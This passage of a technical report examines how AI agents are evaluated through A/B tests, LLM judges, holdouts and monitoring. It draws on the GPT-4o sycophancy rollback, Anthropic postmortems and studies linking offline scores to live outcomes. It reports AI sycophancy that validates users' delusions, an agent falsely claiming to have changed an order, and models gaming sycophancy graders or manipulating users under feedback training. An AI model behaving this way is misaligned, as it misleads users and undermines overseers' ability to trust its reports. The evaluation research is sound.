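OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

A New York Times investigation gives a different account of the testers' warning. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the version won its A/B test because users returned more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone did call it too sycophantic. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the live metrics than to its experts' judgement. If this account is right, OpenAI had the evidence it needed and gave it too little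 weight.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

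OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model before release, and added sycophancy tests to its launch process.

That August, OpenAI measured GPT-5's sycophancy both offline and in live use. On a fixed set of prompts, the main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, a 64% reduction. In a random sample from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). An A/B test can therefore detect sycophancy if someone measures it in both arms. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model trained that way may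 learn forms of sycophancy that its grader misses. If the same kind of grader scored the live replies, both results could overstate the improvement.

### When users approve of bad answers

Sycophancy is hard to catch with user ratings because people like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, which compared replies endorsing a person's behaviour in a conflict with replies disapproving of it. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were about 13% more willing to use the same source again. A team that judged the two versions on ratings and return visits would have picked the sycophantic one.

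Ratings from real use follow a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automatic classifiers to find conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more thumbs-up than average. For some kinds of harm, approval fell below average once users had acted on what the AI told them, so the timing of a rating can change the result.

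The attachment can also last. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people may still have been using GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026. Some of them protested, partly because they found the newer model cold.

Users approve of other bad answers because they can't check them. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a maths tutor that was asked how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. Its working implied the correct answer, 330, but it answered 165, and the person rating the session still gave it ten out of ten. In another example, a simulated customer in tau2-bench left satisfied although the agent had missed one of the T-shirt orders it claimed to have changed.

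*Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found the same problem among students who judged AI answers to questions about digital circuits. On seven of the questions, the students labelled a wrong answer as correct in 68% of their judgements.

Users may prefer a made-up answer to none, even when they doubt it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, and not simply because they believed the answers. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when they were frequent. A support agent that admits it can't find a parcel could therefore lose an A/B test to one that invents a delivery date.

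It is best to measure correctness separately from customer approval in both arms of the test. The company can check its payment records for every refund the agent promised and have experts grade a random sample of conversations without knowing which version produced them. If the new version gets better ratings but more of its promises turn out to be false, the ratings shouldn't decide the release. Asking customers for a second rating two weeks later would also help, though those who reply may not be typical.

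Training on user approval makes the problem worse, because the model learns to produce whatever people approve of. Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) noted that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of cases and doesn't prove that the training caused them.

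### Novelty and slow effects

Customers may try a new version more eagerly because it is new. Suppose the new support agent raises the resolution rate by four percentage points in its first week, two in the second, one in the third and none in the fourth. With equal traffic each week, the average gain over a four-week test is 1.75 points, even though the benefit is gone by the fourth week. Plotting the difference by how long each customer has used the new version would show the decline. A company whose customers contact it only once or twice a year can't do this, but it also has less reason to worry about novelty.

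Other effects take longer to appear than the test lasts. Customers may stop trusting the agent only after its third false promise, and by then the company has shipped the new version. Slow effects can also favour the new version, for example if customers need a month to learn that the agent can now handle refunds.

A *long-term holdout* keeps a small random group of customers on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. If the company holds back 5% of its 2,000 daily conversations for 90 days, it gets about 9,000 conversations on the old version. If those conversations are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference in resolution rates is about one percentage point. A holdout of this size would detect a serious decline but could miss a small one.

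The company can also withhold every change it ships that quarter from the holdout group, to measure their combined effect. That would matter in a case like GPT-4o's, where each change had looked good on its own. But some customers then go without real improvements for months, and engineers have to keep the old version running. If the provider withdraws the old model, the comparison ends early.

Delayed outcome checks take less work. Thirty days after each conversation, even if the test has ended, the company can look up whether the refund arrived, whether the customer had to ask again and whether they have bought anything since. It can do this for both arms of the test. The comparison should include every customer assigned to each arm, because looking only at those who stayed would leave out those the new version drove away.

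### Harm to people outside the conversation

An agent can please its user in ways that harm someone else. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to the other version. When participants wrote letters to the other person in a dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic replies, compared with 75% after replies that disagreed with them.

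The experiments had no neutral version, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They also measured people's intentions and the letters they wrote, rather than what happened to their relationships. Still, a friend or relative who doesn't get an apology never rates the chatbot, so no user metric could record the harm to them. The warmth of the replies made no significant difference to how people judged their own behaviour, which suggests a team can't fix the problem by adjusting the chatbot's tone.

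The same thing can happen in customer support. Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent that refunds buyers with the sellers' money. A new version that grants a refund for every complaint would raise both the resolution rate and buyer satisfaction at honest sellers' expense.

Here the marketplace can add a guardrail metric for sellers, who bear the cost, such as the number of refunds they successfully appeal. It can also ask an expert to review a sample of refunds from the seller's point of view. When the company has no record of how the other person was affected, as in a family argument, the team has to rely on offline tests and on studies like Cheng and colleagues'.

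### Agents that cannot be A/B tested

Some agents have too little traffic for a useful A/B test. If an agent prepares 300 insurance appeals a year and 70% succeed, a year-long test could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points or more. The company would learn more from a backtest in which specialists compare drafts for past cases without knowing which version wrote them. However, the specialists may not prefer the draft that would persuade the insurer.

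An A/B test is a poor choice when a mistake is irreversible and the people affected haven't agreed to take part, as could happen with an agent that adjusts drug doses. Randomisation can still be acceptable when the stakes are high. Medicine has long randomised treatments for serious illness, but those trials have informed consent, safety monitoring and rules for stopping early, which an ordinary product test lacks.

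A safer design randomises which version drafts a decision and requires a qualified person to approve every draft. The team can then compare how often reviewers correct each version. To check that tired reviewers aren't skimming, the team should slip in a few drafts with known errors and make sure the reviewers catch them before anyone acts on them. The comparison covers only the agent with human approval, so it doesn't show what would happen if the agent acted alone.

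### What zero failures can show

Even a large A/B test may say little about rare disasters. Suppose the new version handles 10,000 conversations without a serious failure. If each conversation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

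For 10,000 conversations, that is about 0.03%. The 95% bound therefore allows up to 300 serious failures in a million conversations.

| Conversations with no failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures this allows per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

With 1,000 conversations a day on the new version, collecting enough for the last row would take more than eight years. The bound also assumes that the team notices every failure. If its checks catch only half of them, zero detected failures in 10,000 conversations still allows a true rate of up to about 0.06%. And if the dangerous conversations come mostly from a few vulnerable users, who may not have been in the test, the conversations aren't independent and the bound is too low.

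Showing that the new version is no worse than the old one is even harder. If serious failures rose from one to two in every 10,000 conversations, an A/B test would need roughly 240,000 conversations per arm to detect the increase reliably.

The GPT-5 system card describes this difficulty with emotional dependency and mental distress, which are important but appear in few conversations. Teams can write tests for dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts, and added tests for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that this work led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. Such tests show how the agent behaves in a dangerous situation, but to estimate harm among all users, the team also needs to know how often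 the situation arises.

### Watching the agent after release

Monitoring continues after the A/B test and covers every user, so it can reveal failures that were too rare or developed too slowly to appear in the test. It also catches changes in the agent's surroundings. Fin points out that within three months of an evaluation, the models will have changed and customers will be asking about things that didn't exist before.

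Fin monitors its agent in two layers. Dashboards and alerts track response time, traffic, errors and how close the system is to capacity, along with business measures such as the resolution rate. These can reveal a crash within minutes, but an agent that falsely promises a refund replies promptly and triggers no error. To catch failures like that, judges score samples of live conversations and people keep reading them.

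Judges produce many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose two of the hypothetical company's 2,000 daily conversations contain a serious failure, and its judge flags 90% of bad conversations and passes 95% of good ones. The judge will flag about 102 conversations a day, of which fewer than two are real failures, so people have to review the flags before anyone acts on them. The total is still useful for spotting change, because a jump from 100 flags a day to 200 probably means that something has changed, though the change may be in the judge.

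User reports can reveal problems nobody thought to measure, and they include real examples. Anthropic warns that these reports are sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Users will rarely complain about an answer that flattered them or a mistake they didn't notice.

Anthropic also recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. Staff who read 50 a week have only about a 5% chance each week of seeing a problem that affects one conversation in 1,000, though the chance rises to about 93% over a year. Weekly reading is better for noticing common annoyances that the metrics don't record, such as an agent that apologises in every message.

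All of this is reactive, because the failure has to reach users before anyone can detect it. OpenAI acted on the GPT-4o update within days, but users already had the model by then.

Monitoring also can't establish cause by itself, because it has no control group. Fin deploys to production around 200 times a day, so several releases could coincide with any drop in the resolution rate.

Sharma and colleagues had the same difficulty explaining a longer trend. In conversations that users had rated, potentially harmful patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The timing roughly matched the release of two new Claude models, but the kinds of people giving feedback may also have changed, and the researchers did not attribute the rise to either model. A long-term holdout would help distinguish between such explanations. Without one, a team can roll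 back one change for a random half of users and see whether the problem eases only in that half.

### Two postmortems from Anthropic

Anthropic has twice published detailed accounts of problems that its tests missed and its users reported. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude:

| Introduced | Fault | Effect | Fixed or rolled back |
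|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers, in 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour | Fix began on 4 September |
| 25 August | A wrong setting on one type of server | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| 25–26 August | New code for choosing each token exposed a hidden compiler bug | The most likely token sometimes disappeared from consideration | 4–12 September, depending on the model |

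The first fault shows how an average can hide a serious problem. Suppose it halved the success rate on affected requests, from 70% to 35% (invented figures). With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall rate would fall by only 0.28 percentage points, far too little for most evaluations to detect. With 16% affected, it would fall by 5.6 points. The harm was also uneven, because once one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

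Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks and early releases to small groups. Its evaluations did not detect the faults users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

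Complaints began in early August but looked like ordinary variation in feedback. By late August they had been frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic opened an investigation. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was shared between servers made the misrouting much worse. Reports spiked that day, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the two.

The compiler bug was particularly hard to find. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient. It also developed more sensitive evaluations, added a check for unexpected characters and decided to run quality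 tests continuously on the production systems.

The three Claude Code problems of spring 2026 came from changes to the product. One change lowered the default reasoning effort to cut long periods of thinking, which could make the program look frozen. Anthropic's internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but the company misjudged which mattered more to users. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users kept the default, and Anthropic restored the higher effort after complaints. An A/B test might have revealed users' preference earlier, although a test that measured only reply speed would have favoured the lower setting.

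The memory bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The agent became forgetful and repetitive, and probably used up customers' allowances faster. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's staff. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later gave its code-review tool the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

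The third change was an instruction for the agent to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The drop could have been luck, but it appeared with both models, and removing one instruction took little effort, so Anthropic reverted the change immediately.

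Anthropic says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems. It now plans to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model, and to have more staff use the public version. Changes that might make the agent less capable will also get a broader set of evaluations, a gradual rollout and a *soak period*, in which the change runs for a while before it is released more widely. A soak period could expose a bug like the memory bug if it includes people who leave a session for an hour and then return.

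## Whether a better offline score predicts a better result with users

The hypothetical company needs a nine-week A/B test to detect a one-point gain in its resolution rate. It would like to skip the test if the new agent has already beaten the old one offline, but that is safe only if changes that raise the offline score also tend to raise the live metric. Several companies have compared offline scores with live results across their past changes, and they found anything from a strong link to almost none.

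### Why an accurate judge may not be enough

Suppose the company's judge checks whether the agent clearly explains why it refuses a refund, and the judge's verdicts match an expert's on every reply. A new prompt raises the share of clear explanations from 70% to 80%. The resolution rate still may not change, because customers who don't get a refund may ask for a human however well the agent explains the decision. The judge can therefore measure clarity accurately even if clarity has no effect on what customers do.

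*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes the same gap at a video service, where LLM judges graded short explanations of its recommendations. The judges agreed closely with people, but this did not show whether the explanations helped members. A five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members then compared showing explanations with showing none. With explanations, viewing of titles new to the member rose by 0.2%, and sessions in which the member found something to play rose by 0.3%. Offline grading could not have measured these differences, because the control group had no explanations to grade.

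### Four ways to validate a score

Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an offline score valid.

| What the team compares | Typical evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | A judge and people give the same replies the same labels | Whether better replies change what users do |
| Whole models | A benchmark ranks models in the same order as users do | Whether a small change to one agent helps |
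| Users within one experiment | The score and the outcome for each user | Whether the next change will work the same way |
| Changes across experiments | The offline and online effects of many past changes | Whether the new change resembles the past ones |

A decision to ship without a live test depends on the last row, *trial-level surrogacy*. The term comes from medicine, where a "trial" is a whole experiment, not one attempt at a task, and a surrogate is a measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about. Medical researchers found that a biomarker can track survival across patients even when treatments that improve the biomarker don't reliably improve survival.

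For an AI agent, every change has an *offline effect*, the difference it makes to the offline score, and an *online effect*, the difference it makes to the live metric. Trial-level surrogacy is the degree to which the first predicts the second across many comparable changes. Schultzberg's summary measure is the squared correlation between the true effects,

R² = Cov(offline, online)² / [Var(offline) × Var(online)].

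It is the share of the variation in online effects that a straight-line prediction from offline effects would explain.

The third row of the table is easy to confuse with the fourth. Suppose one change lengthens the agent's replies about returns, and resolution rises because customers wanted the detail. Another change lengthens its replies about parcel tracking, and resolution falls because customers wanted a quick answer. In each experiment, reply length could account for the whole effect, but the team still can't tell whether a third change that lengthens replies will raise or lower resolution. Conversely, offline and online effects could match exactly for every change even if an individual customer's score was a poor predictor of that customer's outcome.

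*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) studies prediction within an experiment, using language models in place of human participants. Its method requires two conditions. First, once the team knows the model's response and the person's characteristics, knowing which version the person saw must add no information about that person's outcome. Second, the relationship between the model's responses and people's must be the same in the new data as in the data used to learn it.

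Persson and colleagues tried the method on headline tests from the news site Upworthy. The models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and a correction learned from human data recovered the rest. For a new change, however, a team generally can't check the two conditions without testing on people. They conclude that A/B tests on language models are "correct only by assumption".

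### What companies have found

Gupta and colleagues compared versions V0 to V10 of Nubank's card-delivery agent. They report a strong positive correlation between the fall in the average failure rate on the judges' criteria and the rise in customer satisfaction, both measured from V0, but don't give a coefficient. To measure satisfaction, customers were asked right after the conversation how likely they were to recommend the service. V8 and V10 cut the failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction the most, by about 37 points. V6 barely improved on either measure. The self-service rate, the share of customers who got help without a human, rose by 29 points over the project.

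Microsoft found much weaker links for the model behind Copilot's inline code suggestions. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares offline scores with the results of 20 live experiments from two phases of development. Most of the correlations are based on 8 to 10 experiments each. The table gives rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and depend only on the order of the results.

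| Offline measure | Live measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on simulated editing sessions | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Score on simulated editing sessions | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Ratio of acceptances to rejections, predicted from recorded reactions | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Ratio of acceptances to rejections, predicted from recorded reactions | Suggested characters still in the code after 5 minutes | 0.10 | −0.24 |
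| Number of times the model suggested nothing | Suggested characters still in the code after 5 minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |

None of the published correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the last two in the table changed sign between phases. In the second row, versions with higher scores in the simulated sessions tended to annoy users more, which would worry a team that relied on those sessions. Microsoft suggests that this score partly reflects how often a model makes suggestions, since a model that makes more suggestions will have more of them dismissed. The benchmark built from recorded reactions did better, because its ratio correlated with dismissals in the expected direction in both phases, though the 95% interval for the first correlation was wide, from −0.95 to −0.09.

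Schultzberg found almost no link between headlines' clarity scores and how often people clicked on them in a public archive of Upworthy's headline tests. GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get. The analysis excluded tests with faulty randomisation or too few views and covered 183 headline changes, each from a separate test. After correction for noise, differences in clarity explained about 2% of the variation in clicks (R² = 0.023).

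The largest comparison of offline scores with user results comes from Meta. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) covers 489 pairs of a candidate version and its control, from 27 experiments on a conversational assistant that uses tools. Each candidate replied to 4,832 fixed test cases, and a classifier trained on real conversations estimated how likely the user would be to return within six hours. A formula fitted to past experiments then converted the difference between candidate and control into a predicted change in engagement over seven days.

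Li and colleagues froze the formula and applied it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of confident predictions that were right with the share of significant live effects that the method detected. The full method scored 81% and never confidently predicted a gain where the live test showed a significant loss, or the reverse. The classifier's raw score, without the formula, scored 34% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times. On an earlier set of experiments, which included data used to develop the method, the raw score had reached 76%, close to the full method's 83%. A team that had validated the raw score on those earlier experiments could have made some bad decisions later.

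The 113 comparisons come from only eight experiments, and many share the same arms, so the result is less certain than their number suggests. Li and colleagues computed every prediction before its experiment began, but chose how to analyse the results after they knew the outcomes. The method also predicts engagement, which is not the same as helping people. The GPT-4o update won its A/B test partly because of its usage results, so an accurate forecast of engagement could have favoured it too.

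A judge may also predict results from a description of the change. In *A/B Agent*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model score written proposals for changing shopping recommendations at the video company Kuaishou. Its overall scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the live results. Given one proposal that had raised the main metric and one that had lowered it, the judge would rank the successful one higher about 87% of the time. This could help a team choose which ideas to build first. But the judge wasn't given the output of the changed system, so the result is little evidence about whether better-graded replies lead to happier users.

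### Why the results differ

Nubank and Microsoft both had only about ten data points per comparison, and a correlation calculated from so few can be far from the true one. But chance is probably not the only reason their results differ.

Each Nubank version built on the earlier ones. V0 could only search a knowledge base and transfer customers to a human. Later versions added a step-by-step procedure, tools for tracking deliveries, detection of frustrated customers and the ability to reissue a card. If offline scores and satisfaction both tend to rise as a team adds features, they will be correlated across versions even if the size of each offline gain doesn't predict the size of the matching live gain. A release decision depends on whether V8 is better than V7, not on whether both are better than V0. V6 is some evidence against this explanation of the correlation, since it came fairly late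 and improved on neither measure, but it is only one version.

The weak control also helped because V0 could do so little that later versions had large effects, which stand out from the scatter. If offline effects explained 90% of the variation among some large changes, they would explain only 26% among changes a fifth of the size with the same scatter around the line. Microsoft mostly wanted to replace several models with one without making the product worse, so many of its true effects were probably small. Its offline scores also missed part of what users experienced. The same final model increased dismissed suggestions by 12% when Microsoft changed only the model, but reduced them by 10% when it also changed how the editor displayed suggestions.

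Neither company tested a representative set of changes. Nobody knows, for example, whether customers would have liked some of the versions that Nubank's judges ruled out.

The best explanation for the Upworthy result is that the judge and the live test measured different things. A headline can win clicks by withholding the point, and the judge rewarded headlines that stated it. Nubank's judges checked for failures that customers would notice, such as not reissuing a card when one was needed, and Meta trained its classifier on whether users came back. Schultzberg chose the Upworthy example partly because of the mismatch, to show that a precise score can still be a poor predictor. The example is weak evidence about judges whose criteria match the live metric.

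### How noise hides a real link

A weak correlation can also come from noise in either the offline or the live result, which makes the observed correlation weaker than the true one.

Schultzberg illustrates this with a support agent. The true offline effects of changes to the agent have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, or a variance of 4. Each offline measurement has a standard error of 1 point, which adds a variance of 1, so the share of the observed variation that is real is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The true online effects are much smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Each A/B test also has a standard error of 0.3 points, so only half of the observed variation in online results is real.

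If the true R² is 0.6, the observed R² will be about

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A team that saw 0.24 might abandon a useful offline test when the real problem was that its A/B tests were too small.

The correction subtracts the variance that comes from noise. The observed variances are 5 offline and 0.18 online, and subtracting the noise variances of 1 and 0.09 leaves true variances of 4 and 0.09. The covariance, about 0.465, needs no correction as long as the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. The corrected squared correlation is therefore 0.465² / (4 × 0.09), or about 0.6.

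The corrected estimate can still be far from the true value. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13. The corrected estimate averaged 0.53, but it was typically off by about 0.17.

Noise could explain much of the Copilot result. Suppose the true R² there was also 0.6 and noise reduced it to 0.24, which is a correlation of 0.49. Ten experiments would then produce a significant result only about 30% of the time, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. Microsoft's results are therefore consistent with either a useful link or none. Noise explains little of the Upworthy score's low R². Schultzberg estimated that noise there would reduce the R² to about 68% of its true value, so correcting for it only raised the R² from about 0.016 to 0.023.

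### The case for fewer live tests and the case for keeping them

Gupta and colleagues conclude that good offline evaluation reduces the need for expensive live experiments. A team with reliable judges can trace a failure to one part of the prompt, fix that part and test again without waiting for slow, sparse customer feedback. At Nubank, this process led to higher satisfaction for all five agents the paper describes.

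Spotify argues that offline tests should screen candidates before live experiments, not replace the experiments. It has rolled back many changes because of harm that no offline test had detected, and it thinks an undetected fall in an important business metric can cost far more than the experiment that would have caught it.

Nubank used its judges mainly to decide which versions to try, and still started each version at 1% of live traffic. Meta also uses its predictions to choose candidates for live tests, and still relies on those tests for launches. Spotify leaves open the possibility that offline tests will one day replace some experiments, if teams keep comparing the two.

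Nubank's evidence supports using judges to choose what to test. It doesn't show that Nubank could have skipped the tests, because a correlation across versions doesn't show how often a version with a better offline score would have made things worse for customers. A team needs to know that risk for the particular change it wants to ship before it can decide whether to skip a test.

### A rule for shipping, testing or killing a change

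Schultzberg uses the record of past changes to decide which new changes need an A/B test. If a live improvement is very likely given the offline result, the team ships the change without a test. If an improvement is very unlikely, the team drops the change. Otherwise, it runs the test.

In the support-agent example, the average past change raised the offline score by 0.5 points and the resolution rate by 0.05 points. The true R² is 0.6, and the other figures are the same as before. The team accepts a 10% risk that a change it ships has no benefit or does harm.

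1. *Predict the online effect.* The slope of the prediction is the covariance divided by the observed offline variance, 0.465 / 5 = 0.093. Each extra point offline is therefore worth about 0.09 points live. For a measured offline gain of *x*, the predicted online effect is 0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5).

2. *Work out how uncertain the prediction is.* The online effects have a variance of 0.09, and the offline result explains 0.465² / 5 = 0.043 of it. The remaining 0.047 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.216 points.

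3. *Find how large the prediction must be.* In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The predicted effect must therefore be at least 1.28 × 0.216, or 0.277 points, for the risk of no improvement to be 10% or less.

4. *Convert that into an offline score.* Solving 0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5) = 0.277 gives *x* = 2.94. Using −0.277 instead gives the point below which the chance of an improvement is less than 10%, *x* = −3.02.

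The team ships changes that score at least 2.94 points above the current version offline, rejects those that score at least 3.02 points below it, and tests the rest with users. A change that gains 2 points offline has a predicted online effect of 0.19 points, but it needs a test because it has about a 19% chance of not helping.

This lets the team decide on about 20% of changes without a live test, shipping 14% and rejecting 6%. Only changes at the threshold carry the full 10% risk. Across all the changes the team ships, about 5% fail to help, and the average gain in resolution is 0.38 points.

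The rule saves more tests when the link is stronger. The table keeps the 10% limit and changes only R².

| True R² | Ship above | Shipped | Killed | Sent to an A/B test | Shipped changes that don't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% | 3.0% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, more than half of the changes still need a live test, because many effects are too close to zero to tell from the offline result whether they are positive or negative. A more precise offline test also helps. Halving its standard error from 1 point to 0.5 would lower the shipping threshold in the main example from 2.94 points to 2.36.

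When the link between offline scores and user results is very weak, the threshold can exceed the largest possible gain. For the Upworthy headlines, the rule required a gain of 134 points on a scale that only goes up to 100, so every change went to an A/B test, which is the right fallback when the threshold can't be met.

The rule covers only whether one live metric improves. Even when R² for that metric is high, a change can still cause the kinds of harm that lead Spotify to roll changes back.

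### How much the rule depends on its assumptions

The calculation uses the true averages, variances and R², but a real team has to estimate them from past changes. Schultzberg simulated this estimation with a true R² of 0.6 and a stricter limit of 5%.

| Past changes | Average share of shipped changes that don't help | Simulated teams that exceeded the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
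| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

A team has only one history, so it may do worse than the average, which looks safe at every history size. With 100 past changes, one team in five would exceed its own limit without knowing it. In the worst single case, 16.8% of the shipped changes failed to help. Setting a stricter limit than the team needs would leave some room for this error.

Few companies have even 100 suitable changes. An A/B test with a standard error of 0.3 points needs about 47,000 independent conversations per version when the resolution rate is 70%. At 2,000 conversations a day, the hypothetical company would need 47 days for each test and almost 13 years to run 100 of them one after another, and it would have replaced the agent several times by then. The rule is more practical for companies with enough traffic to run many large experiments at once.

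Schultzberg's strongest assumption is that the new change comes from the same population as the past ones. A record of prompt edits is little help in predicting the effect of the first change that gives the agent a memory. The record of past changes may also leave out failures. If the team ran A/B tests only on changes that had passed an informal offline check, the usual noise correction can subtract more variation than the remaining data contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R² of 0.6 then appears to be 1, and a team following the resulting rule would ship changes too readily. The team can correct for this if it knows what the old check was, but the check is hard to reconstruct if it was an engineer's gut feeling.

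The errors in the offline and live measurements must also be unrelated. Spotify recommends running judges on the A/B test's own conversations to see whether the version the judge prefers also does better with users. This is a good way to find out what a judge misses, but it conflicts with this requirement. If one arm happens to get easier customers, both its judge scores and its resolution rate will rise, and the two will seem more closely linked than they are. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors made a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.98 and raised the share of bad ships to 11.6%, above the 10% limit. The offline scores used for the rule should therefore come from separate tasks.

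The rule also assumes that effects follow a normal distribution, so that the link between offline and online effects is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. In the simulations, moderate departures from this assumption did little harm, but a hidden mixture of two groups of changes did much more. When one change in five came from a second group with a weaker link, the estimated R² was about right for the whole collection, but 26% of the shipped changes failed to help. A judge that is less accurate on one version than on the other can also distort the offline effect that the rule uses.

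### Why unlike changes should not share one record

Combining different kinds of changes gives a team a longer record, but it can make offline and live effects look related when they aren't. Suppose a company has made many prompt edits and many model upgrades. On average, the edits lower both the offline score and the live metric by 3 units, and the upgrades raise both by 3. Within each group, the offline and live effects are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1.

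When the team combines the groups, the difference between their averages adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance. The pooled R² is 9² / (10 × 10), or 0.81. It reflects only that upgrades do better than edits, which the team already knew, so it can't help the team choose between two prompt edits or two upgrades.

Schultzberg also simulated a less extreme case, with one group of changes that had an R² of 0.72 and another that had an R² of 0.02. The two groups combined had an R² of 0.27. The rule based on both groups shipped 9.8% of the weaker group's changes, and 10.6% of those failed to help, more than twice the 5% limit. A rule based only on the weaker group would have required an offline gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to an A/B test.

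Meta's results may partly reflect this problem. Li and colleagues found the strongest agreement when the candidate and the control were in different capability tiers, and weaker agreement when they were in the same tier. A large gap between models is easy to see both offline and live. The results within a tier are more relevant to a team editing a prompt.

The relationship can vary widely between agents even within one company, as Nubank's results show. The best card-delivery versions cut judged failures by 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by 37. For the debt-management agent, Gupta and colleagues report that failures fell by only 3.5 points while satisfaction rose by 40. For the credit-limit agent, two of the failure rates fell by 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by just 4.5. The agents had different judges and baselines, so these figures aren't directly comparable, and a forecast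 based on one agent could be badly wrong for another.

Schultzberg recommends defining the types of change before looking at the results. The team can then fit a separate line for each type and check whether the slopes differ. It can also predict the live effects of past changes that it left out of the calculation. If the predictions are consistently too high or too low, the team shouldn't rely on that record to judge the new change.

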